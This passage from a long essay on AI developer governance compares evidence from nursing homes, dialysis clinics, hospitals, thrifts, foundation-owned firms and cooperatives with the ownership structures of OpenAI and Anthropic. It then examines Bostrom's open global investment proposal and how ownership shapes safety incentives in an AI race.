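Both companies could also improve their oversight without limiting investors' returns. OpenAI could give the safety committee its own technical staff, and Anthropic could require in its charter that its board approve the release of its most powerful models. Ten full-time experts paid $1 million each would cost OpenAI $10 million a year, or about 0.001% of its valuation, which is unlikely to deter investors.

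## Evidence from other industries on ownership and care

Too few organisations have built frontier AI for anyone to compare their corporate forms statistically. But there are thousands of nursing homes, hospitals and savings institutions, and many have changed owners, so researchers can check what happened to patients and depositors afterwards.

### When profit harms quality

Profit-seeking companies usually have a reason to maintain quality, because customers who dislike a product stop buying it. In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), Henry Hansmann explained that this incentive fails when buyers cannot tell whether they got what they paid for, a problem he called contract failure. For example, a donor who pays a relief agency to feed people abroad cannot see whether the food arrives. An agency with shareholders could deliver half of it and pay out the savings as a dividend. A nonprofit's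 managers cannot pay the savings to themselves, so they have less reason to cheat.

Ordinary customers can have the same difficulty. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, cite evidence that for-profit nursing homes gave residents more sedatives than nonprofit homes did. Sedatives are a cheap way to keep people quiet, and visiting relatives may not notice. In the paper's model, even a selfish founder may choose to run a nonprofit, because customers will pay more if they trust her.

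The founder sells a service at price P and only afterwards chooses its quality, q. Providing it costs c(q), and each extra unit of quality costs more than the last. No court can tell whether the quality was poor. But the founder suffers a non-financial cost, b, for each unit by which she falls short of an ideal quality, q*, because her reputation or her conscience suffers. If she runs a for-profit firm, she maximises

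P − c(q) − b(q* − q)

She improves quality until the next unit would cost exactly b, so c′(q) = b.

If she runs a nonprofit, she cannot take the profit as income, but she can spend it on comforts such as a better office or longer holidays. A dollar spent this way is worth only d to her, where d is less than 1. She therefore maximises

d[P − c(q)] − b(q* − q)

and stops when c′(q) = b/d. Since b/d is larger than b, the nonprofit provides higher quality. For example, let c(q) = q²/2, so that c′(q) = q. If b is 3 and d is 0.5, the for-profit founder chooses a quality of 3 and the nonprofit founder chooses 6.

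Customers foresee this and pay the nonprofit more. If each extra unit of expected quality adds 5 to the price, the founder gains 10.5 by committing to the higher quality. But she also loses half the value of the profit by choosing a nonprofit, so she will choose one only if the profit would be below 21. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that very profitable firms are unlikely to be nonprofits. OpenAI fits this pattern, since it was purely a nonprofit only while it had little to sell, but its need for capital explains the change at least as well.

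Nonprofit status reassures customers only if the founder cannot later convert the firm to a for-profit and keep the profits. Some legal scholars doubt the contract-failure theory more generally. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* argues that contract failure helps to explain why donors prefer nonprofits but confuses matters when applied to customers. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026) finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and argues that it is a mistake to compare only what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain from cheating. A nonprofit manager may gain less, but she also owns no shares that would lose value if customers found out.

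The profit motive can harm quality even when nobody breaks a contract. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, consider a contractor, such as a private prison operator, who finds savings that his contract does not forbid. Suppose hiring less experienced guards saves him $1 million but leads to violence that does $900,000 of harm. If the change costs him $200,000 of effort, he gains $800,000 and goes ahead, even though society loses $100,000 overall.

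A public employee who ran the prison would keep little of the saving, so he would have less reason to look for it. He would also have less reason to look for improvements. In the model, private ownership therefore always lowers costs but can raise or lower quality. It works best when cost-cutting does little harm, or when customers can judge quality and choose between competing suppliers. Hart and colleagues assume that the harm never exceeds the saving. That assumption would be optimistic for AI, where a developer that skips a $1 million test could release a model that does billions of dollars of damage.

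### Nursing homes and dialysis clinics

Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examined what happened when such firms bought American nursing homes. The study covered about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017, including 1,674 that private equity firms bought. It followed 4.2 million patients who entered homes for short stays under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

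After a purchase, the share of patients who died during their stay or in the next 90 days rose by only 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%, relative to other homes. But the purchased homes had also begun to admit healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm. To correct for this, the researchers compared patients according to whether a private equity firm owned the nearest home. Patients tend to choose a home nearby, and who owns the nearest one appears to have little to do with how ill they are. On this comparison, going to a private-equity home raised the risk of death by about 2 percentage points, or 11%. The researchers estimate that this caused about 22,500 extra deaths over twelve years.

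The homes cut the hours of nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, by 3% per patient per day. They employed more registered nurses, who look after the sickest patients, and the risk of death rose proportionally more among healthier patients (14%) than among sicker ones (8%). Their bills to Medicare rose by 8%, and their interest payments more than tripled.

These nursing homes were all run for profit before and after the sale, so the study does not compare companies with nonprofits. It suggests that owners who want large profits quickly can be more dangerous than other profit-seeking owners. Anthropic's founders must hold most of their shares for about a year and can keep control for much longer, so they may have more in common with the homes' previous owners than with the private equity firms.

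The result is also not universal. Gupta and colleagues cite a study of five chains in Ohio that found little decline in quality, though it did not look at deaths, and another that found private equity increased the availability of nurses in homes facing strong competition but reduced it in others. Gupta and colleagues also could not fully account for how private equity firms choose which homes to buy.

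Dialysis, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, is a more standardised treatment. *How Acquisitions Affect Firm Behavior and Performance* (Eliason, Heebsh and colleagues, 2019) examines more than 1,200 takeovers of independent American clinics by large chains, using records of nearly a million patients. The researchers could compare the same clinic before and after a takeover, and often the same patient, because patients attend for years.

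| Measure | Change after takeover |
|---|---|
| Dose of Epogen, an anaemia drug | +129% |
| Patients per employee | +11.7% |
| Medicare payment per treatment | +6.9% |
| Chance that a patient goes into hospital in a given month | +4.2% |
| Chance that a new patient gets a transplant or joins the waiting list within a year | −8.5% |
| Survival rate of new patients | −1.3% to −2.9% |
| Chance that dialysis clears enough waste from the blood | +1.8% |

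These changes were similar where the takeover had left the local market no more concentrated, so weaker competition does not explain them. The chains brought their own methods to the clinics they acquired. Medicare paid a fixed amount for each unit of Epogen, and the chains bought the drug at a discount, so they earned more by giving more of it. The larger doses account for just over half of the increase in profits. Eliason and colleagues found limited evidence that former nonprofits changed more than other clinics.

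The clinics provided more of what Medicare paid for and less of what it did not, such as help in getting a transplant. In 2011 Medicare began making a single payment for each treatment, including the drugs, and clinics sharply reduced their use of Epogen, although new safety warnings also contributed. The same companies still owned most of the clinics, so the new payment system changed their behaviour without changing their corporate form.

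### Hospitals that became for-profit

Hospitals allow a more direct comparison, because many have converted from nonprofit to for-profit. Gabriel Picone, Shin-Yi Chou and Frank Sloan (2002), in *Are For-Profit Hospital Conversions Harmful to Patients and to Medicare?*, found that death rates rose in the first one or two years after conversion, while staff numbers fell and profits increased. The harm was much smaller after that. They found no similar harm when for-profit hospitals became public or nonprofit, so the disruption of changing owners probably does not fully explain the results.

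A later and larger study by Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha (2014) was more reassuring. It compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not. Profit margins improved by 1.8 percentage points more at the converted hospitals, but the researchers found no difference in how death rates changed. Deaths are much harder to overlook than the aspects of quality that patients and researchers both tend to miss, so this is good evidence that a hospital can become for-profit without harming its patients. Some of the converted hospitals might have closed without a buyer, in which case a small decline in quality could have been worth accepting.

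Nonprofit hospitals can also pursue money as eagerly as companies do. In *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000), Mark Duggan studied a Californian scheme that paid hospitals extra for treating many poor patients. Private nonprofit hospitals responded just as for-profit hospitals did, attracting the most profitable of these patients and leaving the others to public hospitals. They then saved much of the extra money instead of spending it on care. Their managers wanted a surplus even though the non-distribution constraint prevented anyone from pocketing it.

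Nonprofits may be slower to adapt as well. Hansmann, Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan (2003) found in *Ownership Form and Trapped Capital in the Hospital Industry* that for-profit hospitals responded most to falling demand and non-religious nonprofits responded least. A nonprofit has no shareholders asking for their money back, so it can keep half-empty wards open for years. The same slowness could waste money at an AI developer, but it might be welcome if the rest of the industry was expanding too fast.

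Profit-seeking owners often manage organisations better by conventional standards. Nicholas Bloom, Christos Genakos and colleagues scored more than 10,000 organisations in 20 countries on how well they monitored their work, set targets and rewarded good performance (*Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, 2012). Firms owned by private equity or by many small shareholders typically scored well, while government-owned and founder-owned firms usually scored badly. This is compatible with the deaths in nursing homes, because an organisation that is good at meeting targets will harm people more efficiently if its targets are wrong.

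### Savings institutions and other people's losses

American savings institutions, or thrifts, take deposits and lend mainly for housing. Stock thrifts belong to shareholders, while mutual thrifts have no shares and formally belong to their depositors. The government insures deposits at both kinds, so they closely parallel a company that can take risks at the public's expense.

Suppose a thrift has $102 million of assets and $100 million of insured deposits, so its shareholders own $2 million. It can back a property scheme that is equally likely to gain $10 million or lose $12 million, an average loss of $1 million. If the scheme succeeds, the shareholders will have $12 million. If it fails, they will have nothing, and the deposit insurer will cover the other $10 million of losses. The shareholders will therefore have $6 million on average, three times what they started with. The managers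 of a mutual would have less reason to back the scheme, because they could not pay themselves the $10 million gain and might lose their jobs if it failed.

*Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry* (Esty, 1997) found that the profits of stock thrifts varied more than those of mutuals between 1982 and 1988. Mutuals that converted to stock ownership then invested more in risky assets, and their profits became more variable. *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (Esty, 1997) followed two thrifts that had been similar until 1983. One converted to stock ownership, only then adopted a riskier strategy, and eventually failed, but it still made large payments to its controlling shareholders.

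The same pattern appeared in the housing crash of 2007 to 2013. Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger (2025), in *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust*, found that small mutual thrifts failed at a much lower rate than small stock thrifts. The difference remained after they controlled for local economic conditions and other differences between the thrifts. Construction and land development was the only type of lending in which a concentration of loans predicted failure.

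Ownership may not be the whole reason. Managers who wanted to grow quickly may have been more likely to convert. Conversion also brought in a lot of new money, which a thrift then had to lend. Many New England savings banks converted during a property boom. Of those that converted between 1984 and 1990, 22% later failed, compared with 7.5% of the region's other savings banks. Some of the converted banks might have lent more carefully if they had sold fewer shares or converted in a quieter year for property.

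Taking more risk can also be an improvement. Simons (1992) describes an argument that managers of mutuals prefer safer but less profitable projects, and that converting a thrift to stock ownership makes it more efficient by aligning its managers' interests with those of stockholders. This defence is reasonable if the stockholders bear the losses, but much weaker if an insurer does. Thrifts became more cautious after 1989, when the government made it credible that it would not rescue failed institutions. The government achieved this by changing who would pay for a failure, without turning stock thrifts back into mutuals.

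### Companies owned by foundations

Foundations control many large Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Such companies are rare in the United States, partly because tax law since 1969 has generally stopped private foundations from holding more than 20% of a business.

*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed at least as well as other listed companies. Economists might expect them to do badly, since nobody who controls them gains personally from their profits. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than companies with other owners.

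Selection probably explains part of this. A founder usually gives a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, and statistical controls for size and industry cannot fully correct for that earlier success. However, many founders chose a foundation because they had no suitable heir or wanted to avoid inheritance tax, and these reasons have little to do with how cautious the company already was. Foundation ownership itself therefore plausibly accounts for some of the low borrowing and stable management, but it is much less certain that it accounts for the profits.

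How the foundation is organised also seems to matter. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Hansmann and Thomsen found that Danish companies performed better when their foundation kept some distance from them, for example by having different people on the two boards. By this standard the OpenAI Foundation, which shares nearly all its directors with the company, is badly designed. But they measured financial performance, and a foundation that is good at supervising profits might not be good at supervising safety.

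Carlsberg's history shows how foundation control can conflict with raising capital. The foundation's charter required it to own at least 51% of the shares, so if the company sold $100 million of new shares, the foundation had to buy $51 million of them unless it already owned more than the minimum. In 2007 the foundation changed the rule to 25% of the shares and 51% of the votes, which let it keep control while accepting a smaller share of the profits. The next year Carlsberg sold about 30 billion kroner of new shares, then roughly $6 billion, to help pay for its part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle.

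The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares and 77% of the votes. In May 2025 the company announced that it would replace its chief executive, citing the fall in its share price since mid-2024 as one reason. That autumn the company's chair and the other independent directors left after disagreeing with the foundation over how much of the board to replace, and the foundation's own chair became chair of the company. These events count against the criticism that foundations fail to hold managers to account. They also show that a foundation with secure control may still react to the stock market.

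Foundation ownership also does not guarantee that a company will treat its customers well. A US Senate investigation published in 2021 found that Novo Nordisk and its competitor Sanofi had closely followed each other in raising the price of insulin, which many diabetics cannot live without. In 2023, Eli Lilly, an ordinary shareholder-owned company, announced cuts to its US insulin prices two weeks before Novo Nordisk did. Novo Nordisk's foundation spends its income on medical research and other good causes, so higher insulin prices meant it could do more good elsewhere. A foundation that owned an AI developer would face a similar temptation.

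### What carries over to AI

Buyers of AI find it even harder to judge safety than relatives do when judging a nursing home. A company that uses Claude can see whether it writes good software, but not how it will behave in a situation found once in ten million conversations, or which tests Anthropic left out. Contract-failure theory therefore predicts that profit-seeking developers will make their models useful but may neglect the kinds of safety customers cannot see. The dialysis chains behaved similarly when they gave more of the drug that earned them money and put fewer patients forward for transplants.

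In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a founder accepts the limits of a nonprofit because customers will pay more for the quality she promises. Suppose quality instead means how well a developer protects people who never use its products. If customers pay nothing extra for this protection, the founder gains nothing by committing herself to it and will prefer a for-profit firm, however small the profit. Even a founder who cares a great deal about outsiders will prefer one, because she can protect them as much as she likes and keep the rest of the money. She might still choose a nonprofit to bind her successors, which the model leaves out, but customers would not pay her more for doing so. The shortage of nonprofit AI developers is therefore poor evidence that the public would be worse off with them.

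Thrifts are a better guide to these outside harms than hospitals, because thrift shareholders could leave large losses to someone else. The comparison with AI is still imperfect, because deaths caused by an AI system can't be undone in the way that the deposit insurer could repay a failed thrift's savers in full.

The need for capital makes the more careful forms much harder to copy. A mutual thrift can grow slowly by keeping its profits, and a nonprofit hospital can borrow against its future fees. Novo Nordisk paid for most of its growth by selling medicines. None of them had to find $100 billion within a few years to stay in business. A foundation could more realistically take over a developer that already had revenue on the scale of Anthropic's than build one from nothing, but the founders or shareholders would have to give it control.

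Competition between AI developers also limits what one careful organisation can achieve. A mutual thrift that stays out of a property boom keeps its depositors' money safe whatever rival stock thrifts do, and a good nursing home protects its own residents. A careful AI developer cannot protect the public from its rivals. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, for a total risk of about 5%. If one adopts an organisational form that halves its own risk, the total falls only to about 4.5%. The total could even rise if the careful developer lost customers to the other four and they used the extra revenue to move faster.

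## Cooperatives

Mutual thrifts formally belong to their depositors, and cooperatives apply the same idea to many other kinds of business. A cooperative's owners are its workers, customers or suppliers.

Suppose an AI developer has a surplus of $10 billion. In a worker cooperative, the money would go to the staff, perhaps in proportion to their pay. In a customer cooperative, a bank that accounted for 1% of sales might get a $100 million rebate or pay lower prices. Members also have the votes. In a worker cooperative, the chief scientist and the receptionist have one vote each. Anthropic's employees, by contrast, own very valuable shares but cannot outvote the founders. Cooperatives whose members are companies often give the biggest users more votes.

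### Why investors own most firms

*The Ownership of Enterprise* (Hansmann, 1996) gives the best-known account of when cooperatives succeed, and *Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann, 2006) restates it. Hansmann calls everyone who supplies a firm or buys from it a patron, including suppliers of capital. The owners are the patrons who control the firm and keep its net earnings.

Patrons who don't own a firm have to protect themselves by contract, which is difficult if they depend on the firm or know much less than its managers do. For example, a hospital that has built its records system around one AI model may have to accept a steep price rise. If hospitals owned the developer, they would gain nothing by overcharging themselves. But ownership also has costs, because owners bear the firm's risks and have to supervise its managers and agree on what they want. Hansmann expects ownership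 to go to the group that minimises the total of these costs and the contracting costs of patrons who aren't owners.

That group is often the investors, who can spread their savings across many companies and nearly all want more money. Workers' aims differ more. Hansmann (1998), in *Employee Ownership Of Firms*, concludes that employee ownership is relatively efficient in many circumstances, provided the employees in control have very similar interests. Partners in a law firm, for example, do similar work for similar pay, but an AI developer's researchers might vote to spend the next $10 billion on training a model while its sales staff would prefer higher pay.

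Worker ownership is much harder still when a company needs a lot of capital. Members who invest in their own workplace can lose their savings and their jobs at the same time. In the 1980s, sellers advertised shares in the most profitable plywood cooperatives in the American north-west at over $80,000 each, which could be most of a worker's wealth. Investors paid $119.5 billion for shares in Anthropic in November 2026. To raise the same amount, its 5,300 employees would have had to contribute about $22.5 million each.

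Kremer (1997) finds it puzzling that worker cooperatives are rare, because they can avoid corporate income tax by paying out profits as wages. Cooperatives may be rare because members vote for fairly equal pay and the most skilled people leave for firms that pay more. This would be a serious problem for an AI developer whose rivals offer top researchers very high pay.

### Members who will leave

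Economists also expect members of some cooperatives to vote against good long-term investments, a tendency they call the horizon problem. Suppose a project costs each member $100,000 today and pays each member $20,000 a year for ten years. Ignoring interest, a member who stays for all ten years gets back $200,000. But a member who plans to leave in three years will get back only $60,000, so she loses $40,000 and votes no. Anyone who expects to leave in less than five years would also lose money and so has the same reason to vote no.

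A shareholder in the same position could sell her shares to someone willing to pay for the remaining seven years of income. Burdín (2013) explains in *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?* that the problem therefore applies to cooperatives whose members own the assets collectively and take nothing with them when they leave. It does not apply where members own shares that rise in value with the firm.

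However, a cooperative can come to an end if its members can sell their shares. Olympia Veneer, the first of the plywood cooperatives, opened in 1921 and became extremely profitable. It bought out departing members and replaced them with employees who owned no shares, until only a few of its workers were owners. In 1954, the remaining owners sold the mill to a conventional company. Members of a cooperative that owned a successful AI model would have a far stronger reason to sell.

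Cooperatives seem to invest more than the theory predicts. Pérotin (2015), in *What Do We Really Know About Workers' Cooperatives?*, reports that French and Italian cooperatives and the Mondragon group reinvest considerably more of their profit than their rules require. In a French comparison of seven groups of industries, cooperatives' fixed assets grew faster than other firms' in four groups and at the same rate in three. Members who hope to keep their jobs for decades may see this reinvested profit as insurance. Staff who expect to change employer every few years, as many AI researchers do, would have less reason to see it that way.

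### How worker cooperatives perform

The plywood industry offers an unusually fair comparison, because cooperatives and conventional mills used the same machines to make the same product in the same region. *Participation and Productivity* (Craig and Pencavel, 1995) examines 34 mills in Washington state between 1968 and 1986, of which seven were cooperatives, 19 were unionised conventional mills and eight were conventional mills without unions. It estimates that the cooperatives produced 6% to 14% more from the same labour, logs and machinery, which Craig and Pencavel considered too small a difference to be a major advantage. Cooperatives also needed only one or two supervisors per shift, compared with six or seven at conventional mills, because members watched one another.

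When plywood prices fell, the cooperatives cut pay and kept everyone working, while the other mills cut jobs and hours. The cooperatives had more trouble raising money. Banks usually wanted a mortgage on the plant or a ceiling on members' pay, and the most common outside lender was a federal agency for small businesses.

Wider evidence also contradicts the idea that cooperatives are small and fragile. Pérotin cites Italian data from 1994 in which cooperatives averaged 284 workers and other firms 228. Burdín followed new firms in Uruguay from 1997 to 2009, left out very small ones, allowed for cooperatives' tax advantages, and found that worker-managed firms were 29% less likely to close at any given time. According to Pérotin, this advantage came from services, and the two kinds of firm were equally likely to close in manufacturing and transport.

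These studies cover only cooperatives that were successfully started. British data from the early 1980s, which Pérotin also reviews, show that founders chose the cooperative form less often in industries with heavy capital needs or volatile profits. Frontier AI has both to an extreme degree, so good survival rates in Uruguayan services are weak evidence that a cooperative could enter it.

People who argue that worker cooperatives can grow large usually cite Mondragon. It had about 80,000 workers in 2015, but only 40.3% of them were members, because the group's 110 cooperatives had 289 subsidiaries that were not cooperatives. Its best-known business, the appliance maker Fagor Electrodomésticos, became insolvent in 2013 with about 5,600 employees, after the other cooperatives refused to put in more money. The group found new jobs or early retirement for most of Fagor's members, though many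 lost savings they had invested in the company. In December 2022 the members of two of the group's largest industrial cooperatives, Orona and Ulma, voted to leave. Mondragon's cooperatives did support one another, but that support had limits even at sums that would be small for a frontier AI developer.

### SWIFT and Visa

Cooperatives of companies have grown much larger. In 1973, 239 banks founded SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. More than 11,000 institutions now use it. They all need a reliable shared messaging system, and none wants a rival to own it, so SWIFT fits Hansmann's theory very well. It is also cheap to run by AI standards, with annual revenue of about €1 billion, roughly what Anthropic took in each week in the third quarter of 2026.

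Visa belonged to its member banks until its restructuring in 2007 and stock-market listing in 2008. It had 1.4 billion cards in circulation and described itself as twice the size of its nearest competitor, according to American Banker's *Visa to Consolidate Regions, Go Public*. The members' stakes were far from equal, and insideARM's *Visa Announces Earnings, Restructuring in Advance of IPO* reported that JPMorgan Chase alone owned 23.4% of Visa USA.

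Visa told its members that the restructuring would help it compete and make decisions faster. Most analysts thought lawsuits were the real reason, according to American Banker's *Visa Takes Care Of Old Business*. Merchants claimed the fees they paid on card transactions amounted to price-fixing. Competing banks jointly owned the body that set those fees, so it looked much more like a cartel than an independent company setting its own prices would. In the 2007 fiscal year, Visa USA set aside $2.7 billion for litigation, three-quarters of its operating revenue, and lost $1.1 billion.

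Digital Transactions reported that Visa planned to use the proceeds of its listing to buy back members' shares and pay into a fund for legal claims. Visa had become the largest card network without public shareholders, so it hardly needed them to grow. The member banks did very well from the change. By 2024, one class of shares that American members had received in the reorganisation was worth more than $100 billion, according to Davis Polk's *Visa Class B stockholder liquidity program and $100 billion exchange offer*.

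### Cooperative projects in AI

The Living Library's *5 Ways Cooperatives Can Shape the Future of AI* counts only "a handful" of AI cooperatives. Most of the recent projects would run or adapt existing models rather than train frontier ones.

PrivateAI 1000 plans a member-owned service that would run open-weight models on shared hardware. Its target budget of $200,000 would pay for less than three minutes of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure at the late-2026 rate. It had not yet formed a legal entity or opened its refundable $200 reservations. The Canadian cooperatives Hypha and CanTrust are studying whether they could build a set of AI tools under cooperative control, according to CWCF, the country's federation of worker cooperatives.

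*An AI (compute) cooperative*, by Belshaw, describes co/core, whose members share their own computers to run AI for one another. Graze, in a post apparently about the same project, calls it an experiment with a single exchange running and warns people not to trust it with confidential work. The project's founders hope it will grow into a computing network that no single owner can take over.

Data cooperatives pool their members' personal data, control who uses it and share any benefits, as Hypha's *The Other AI* explains. They need little capital, and a large cooperative could refuse to supply data to a developer it considered careless. But the refusal would do little harm to a developer that can get similar data elsewhere.

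Project Tapestry is much more ambitious. The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM, Meta and Intel, wants institutions and countries to jointly train an open model. Each participant would keep control of its data and could adapt the model. The project is a consortium rather than a legal cooperative, and it was still assembling its first contributors when it announced a founding workshop in Paris for May 2026, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*. The Alliance has more than 200 member organisations. If 200 of them each paid $10 million a year, the total of $2 billion would cover less than three weeks of Anthropic's computing.

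### Could customers pay for a frontier developer?

A consortium of much larger customers could in principle raise enough. A thousand companies paying $100 million each would raise $100 billion, not far below what Anthropic raised by selling shares in November 2026.

Customers have financed expensive technology before. In 2012 the chipmakers Intel, TSMC and Samsung paid about €3.85 billion for 23% of ASML and committed another €1.38 billion to its research, because they wanted its new chipmaking machines sooner. They could not buy such machines elsewhere, so the investment made sense to them even if the shares did badly. But ASML remained an ordinary listed company, and the three customers could later sell their shares at a profit.

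AI customers have less reason to invest, since most can switch to another developer's model. A company that puts in $100 million for cheaper service will regret it if another developer releases something better six months later. It may also prefer to buy the service as a non-member and let others put up the money. The consortium could attract more money by letting members sell their shares at a profit, but they would then start to think like ordinary investors.

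Customer ownership becomes more attractive if only one or two developers survive and businesses come to depend on them, but by then buying control of one could cost trillions of dollars. Governments could afford this more easily, but a consortium of states raises different questions about control. A private consortium would also have to avoid the kind of legal trouble Visa had. If competing banks jointly decided what an AI model could do and what outsiders paid for it, the outsiders might well sue.

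### Caution or cheaper service

*Who should control AI?* (Griffin, 2025) argues that employees should elect AI companies' boards, because employees understand the technology and have often exposed misconduct. Its model is the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, where employees can hold shares with ten votes each. This lets them control the company with just over 9.1% of its shares. If the 15% of Anthropic's shares covered by staff options and stock units carried ten votes each and all other shares carried one, that 15% would have 64% of the votes.

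OpenAI's experience in November 2023 makes this less reassuring. Nearly all the staff demanded Sam Altman's return after the board dismissed him, so a board they had elected would probably have kept him. The staff had a financial reason to want him back because they held equity they could sell. Members of a true cooperative would not hold such equity, but a delay that cost the cooperative money would still reduce their pay.

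Surveys that Craig and Pencavel cite found far more injuries at the cooperative plywood mills than at conventional ones, even though the cooperatives' members owned the business and worked beside the machines. Members may have reported accidents more readily, but one of the researchers thought this explained only part of the difference and that the cooperatives gave safety a very low priority. If workers take such risks with their own safety, they may not be much more careful with other people's.

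Customers would want protection from harms that affect them directly. In 2016 thieves used the Bangladesh central bank's connection to SWIFT to steal $81 million. SWIFT then required its users to adopt a set of security controls, although former directors and managers told Reuters that it had long neglected weak security at smaller banks. The merchants who sued Visa were not members, and the banks profited from the fees the merchants complained about.

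Customer ownership has one advantage in a race. A company that uses AI can buy it from whichever developer succeeds, so it loses little if its cooperative comes second. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this corresponds to an enmity close to zero, and teams with such owners would have little reason to cut safety. This would help most if customers owned all the leading developers, and less if members wanted the cooperative's models to give them an edge over their competitors.

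Members will also want more caution when more of the potential victims are members. Suppose a release would save members $2 billion but do $10 billion of expected harm, spread evenly across the economy. If members make up 10% of the economy, they bear $1 billion of the harm and should vote for the release, but if they make up 30%, they bear $3 billion and should vote to wait. A cooperative could admit hospitals, schools and consumer groups so that its members bear more of the harm, but they would then have less in common and find it harder to agree on other decisions.

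## Open share ownership compared with state-run projects

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would let almost anyone in the world own part of an AI developer, whereas a customer cooperative restricts ownership to the people who use its product. His paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) gives the fullest argument that a company with shareholders is the best realistic organisation for developing advanced AI. He regards today's companies as a rough version of this model, and says he offers it for comparison with others rather than out of strong conviction.

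### What Bostrom proposes

His main example is AGI Corp, an imaginary publicly traded American company. Private investors, pension funds, charities and foreign governments could buy its shares, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. Its board would meet more often than most boards and have more resources for internal oversight. The US government would set safety rules and could forbid a release or stop work on more advanced models until the company met those rules.

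Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one such company or several. A single company would have a large lead, which would give it time for safety work. Governments could create that lead by subsidising the company, restricting its rivals' access to chips and letting it buy those rivals despite antitrust law. A version with several companies would be much closer to the present industry.

Investors would also need to believe that no government will seize the company once it becomes immensely valuable. Bostrom suggests public pledges, treaties, and keeping some data centres and models abroad. He also suggests giving several countries cryptographic keys, so that the data centres run only while enough of those countries keep sending approval. If six of nine countries had to approve, any four could shut the data centres down by withholding approval.

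One of his three reasons for preferring this model is that property law is older and better tested than any institution invented for AGI would be. International agreements have a mixed record. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946. Congress can also override a treaty by passing a later law. By contrast, the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and foreign shareholders can sue for the money.

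The courts may take too long to help AGI Corp's shareholders, though. Bostrom mentions the Black Hills of South Dakota, which the US Army seized from the Sioux in 1877 in breach of a treaty. In 1980, more than a century later, the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million.

Wide ownership also gives powerful people at home and abroad a personal interest in leaving the company alone, and gives rival countries a share in its success. Bostrom also thinks the model is feasible, because people can buy shares now, whereas AI companies, their staff and their investors would resist nationalisation, and a treaty could take years to negotiate.

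### Is a company fairer than a national project?

Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to dispute the common assumption that a government project would share the benefits of AGI more fairly than a company would. This measure of inequality runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything.

If a fraction p of the world's people own a project equally and everyone else owns nothing, the coefficient is 1 − p. Americans make up about 4.2% of the world's population, so a project they all owned equally would score about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that world share ownership scores between 0.90 and 0.92, the same as a project owned equally by 8% to 10% of humanity. That is roughly 650 million to 820 million people, compared with about 340 million Americans.

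His estimate describes shareholders in general, but founders and staff own a large part of most AI companies. If a tiny group holds a fraction s of a company, and the rest has a coefficient of g, the coefficient for the whole company is

1 − (1 − s)(1 − g)

The table applies this formula to Anthropic and to SpaceX, which owns xAI, on the assumption that outsiders' stakes are as unequal as share ownership worldwide. The figure for Musk's share of the votes comes from Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* and dates from shortly before SpaceX listed.

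| Arrangement | Insiders' share | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Project that all Americans own equally | None | 0.96 |
| World share ownership | None | 0.90–0.92 |
| Anthropic: claims on profits | About 24% (founders' shares, staff options and stock units) | 0.92–0.94 |
| Anthropic: votes on general matters | About 61% (founders) | 0.96–0.97 |
| SpaceX: votes | About 85% (Musk) | 0.99 |

Bostrom's conclusion therefore holds for Anthropic's profits but not for its votes, which are at least as unequal as those in the imaginary American project. However, he thinks it optimistic to assume that Americans would control such a project equally. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman didn't learn of it until after he became president.

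The coefficient also doesn't show who gains. Suppose AGI produces $10 trillion of profit. If all Americans shared it equally, a cleaner in Ohio with no savings would get about $29,000. Under share ownership she would get nothing, and a cleaner in Malawi with no savings would get nothing under either arrangement. Only people with savings would gain from replacing the national project with share ownership, including many outside America.

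Bostrom replies that a realistic alternative would give the world's poor even less. Governments could tax the company's profits, and charities or sovereign wealth funds could buy shares on behalf of people who cannot afford them. These are good answers if someone takes these steps. A government that wanted to help the poor could also tax a national project's customers or pay out its profits abroad, so redistribution does not clearly favour either model.

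Most people who own shares do not cast the votes themselves. The fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies of the S&P 500. Bostrom compares them to elected politicians, who also act for many people. The comparison makes the funds seem more representative than they are, because savers usually choose an index fund for its low fees and few know how it votes.

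### Owning part of a rival

Wide shareholding might also make a race less dangerous. In the earlier example, two developers are each worth $1.5 trillion if they win and $500 billion if they lose, and their owners would each choose a safety level of 0.75 in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. If the owners swap a fifth of their shares, each has $1.3 trillion after a win and $700 billion after a defeat. Losing then leaves an owner 46% poorer than winning would, instead of two-thirds poorer, and both owners would choose complete safety.

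Bostrom hopes that countries would respond in a similar way, but he expects only a small effect. He accepts that China might continue its own projects even if it owned many shares in American companies, particularly if the United States restricted exports of the best AI. Dividends will not much reassure a government that fears losing a war, and its shares have value only if the winner honours them. He thinks shareholding could be the deciding factor if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous.

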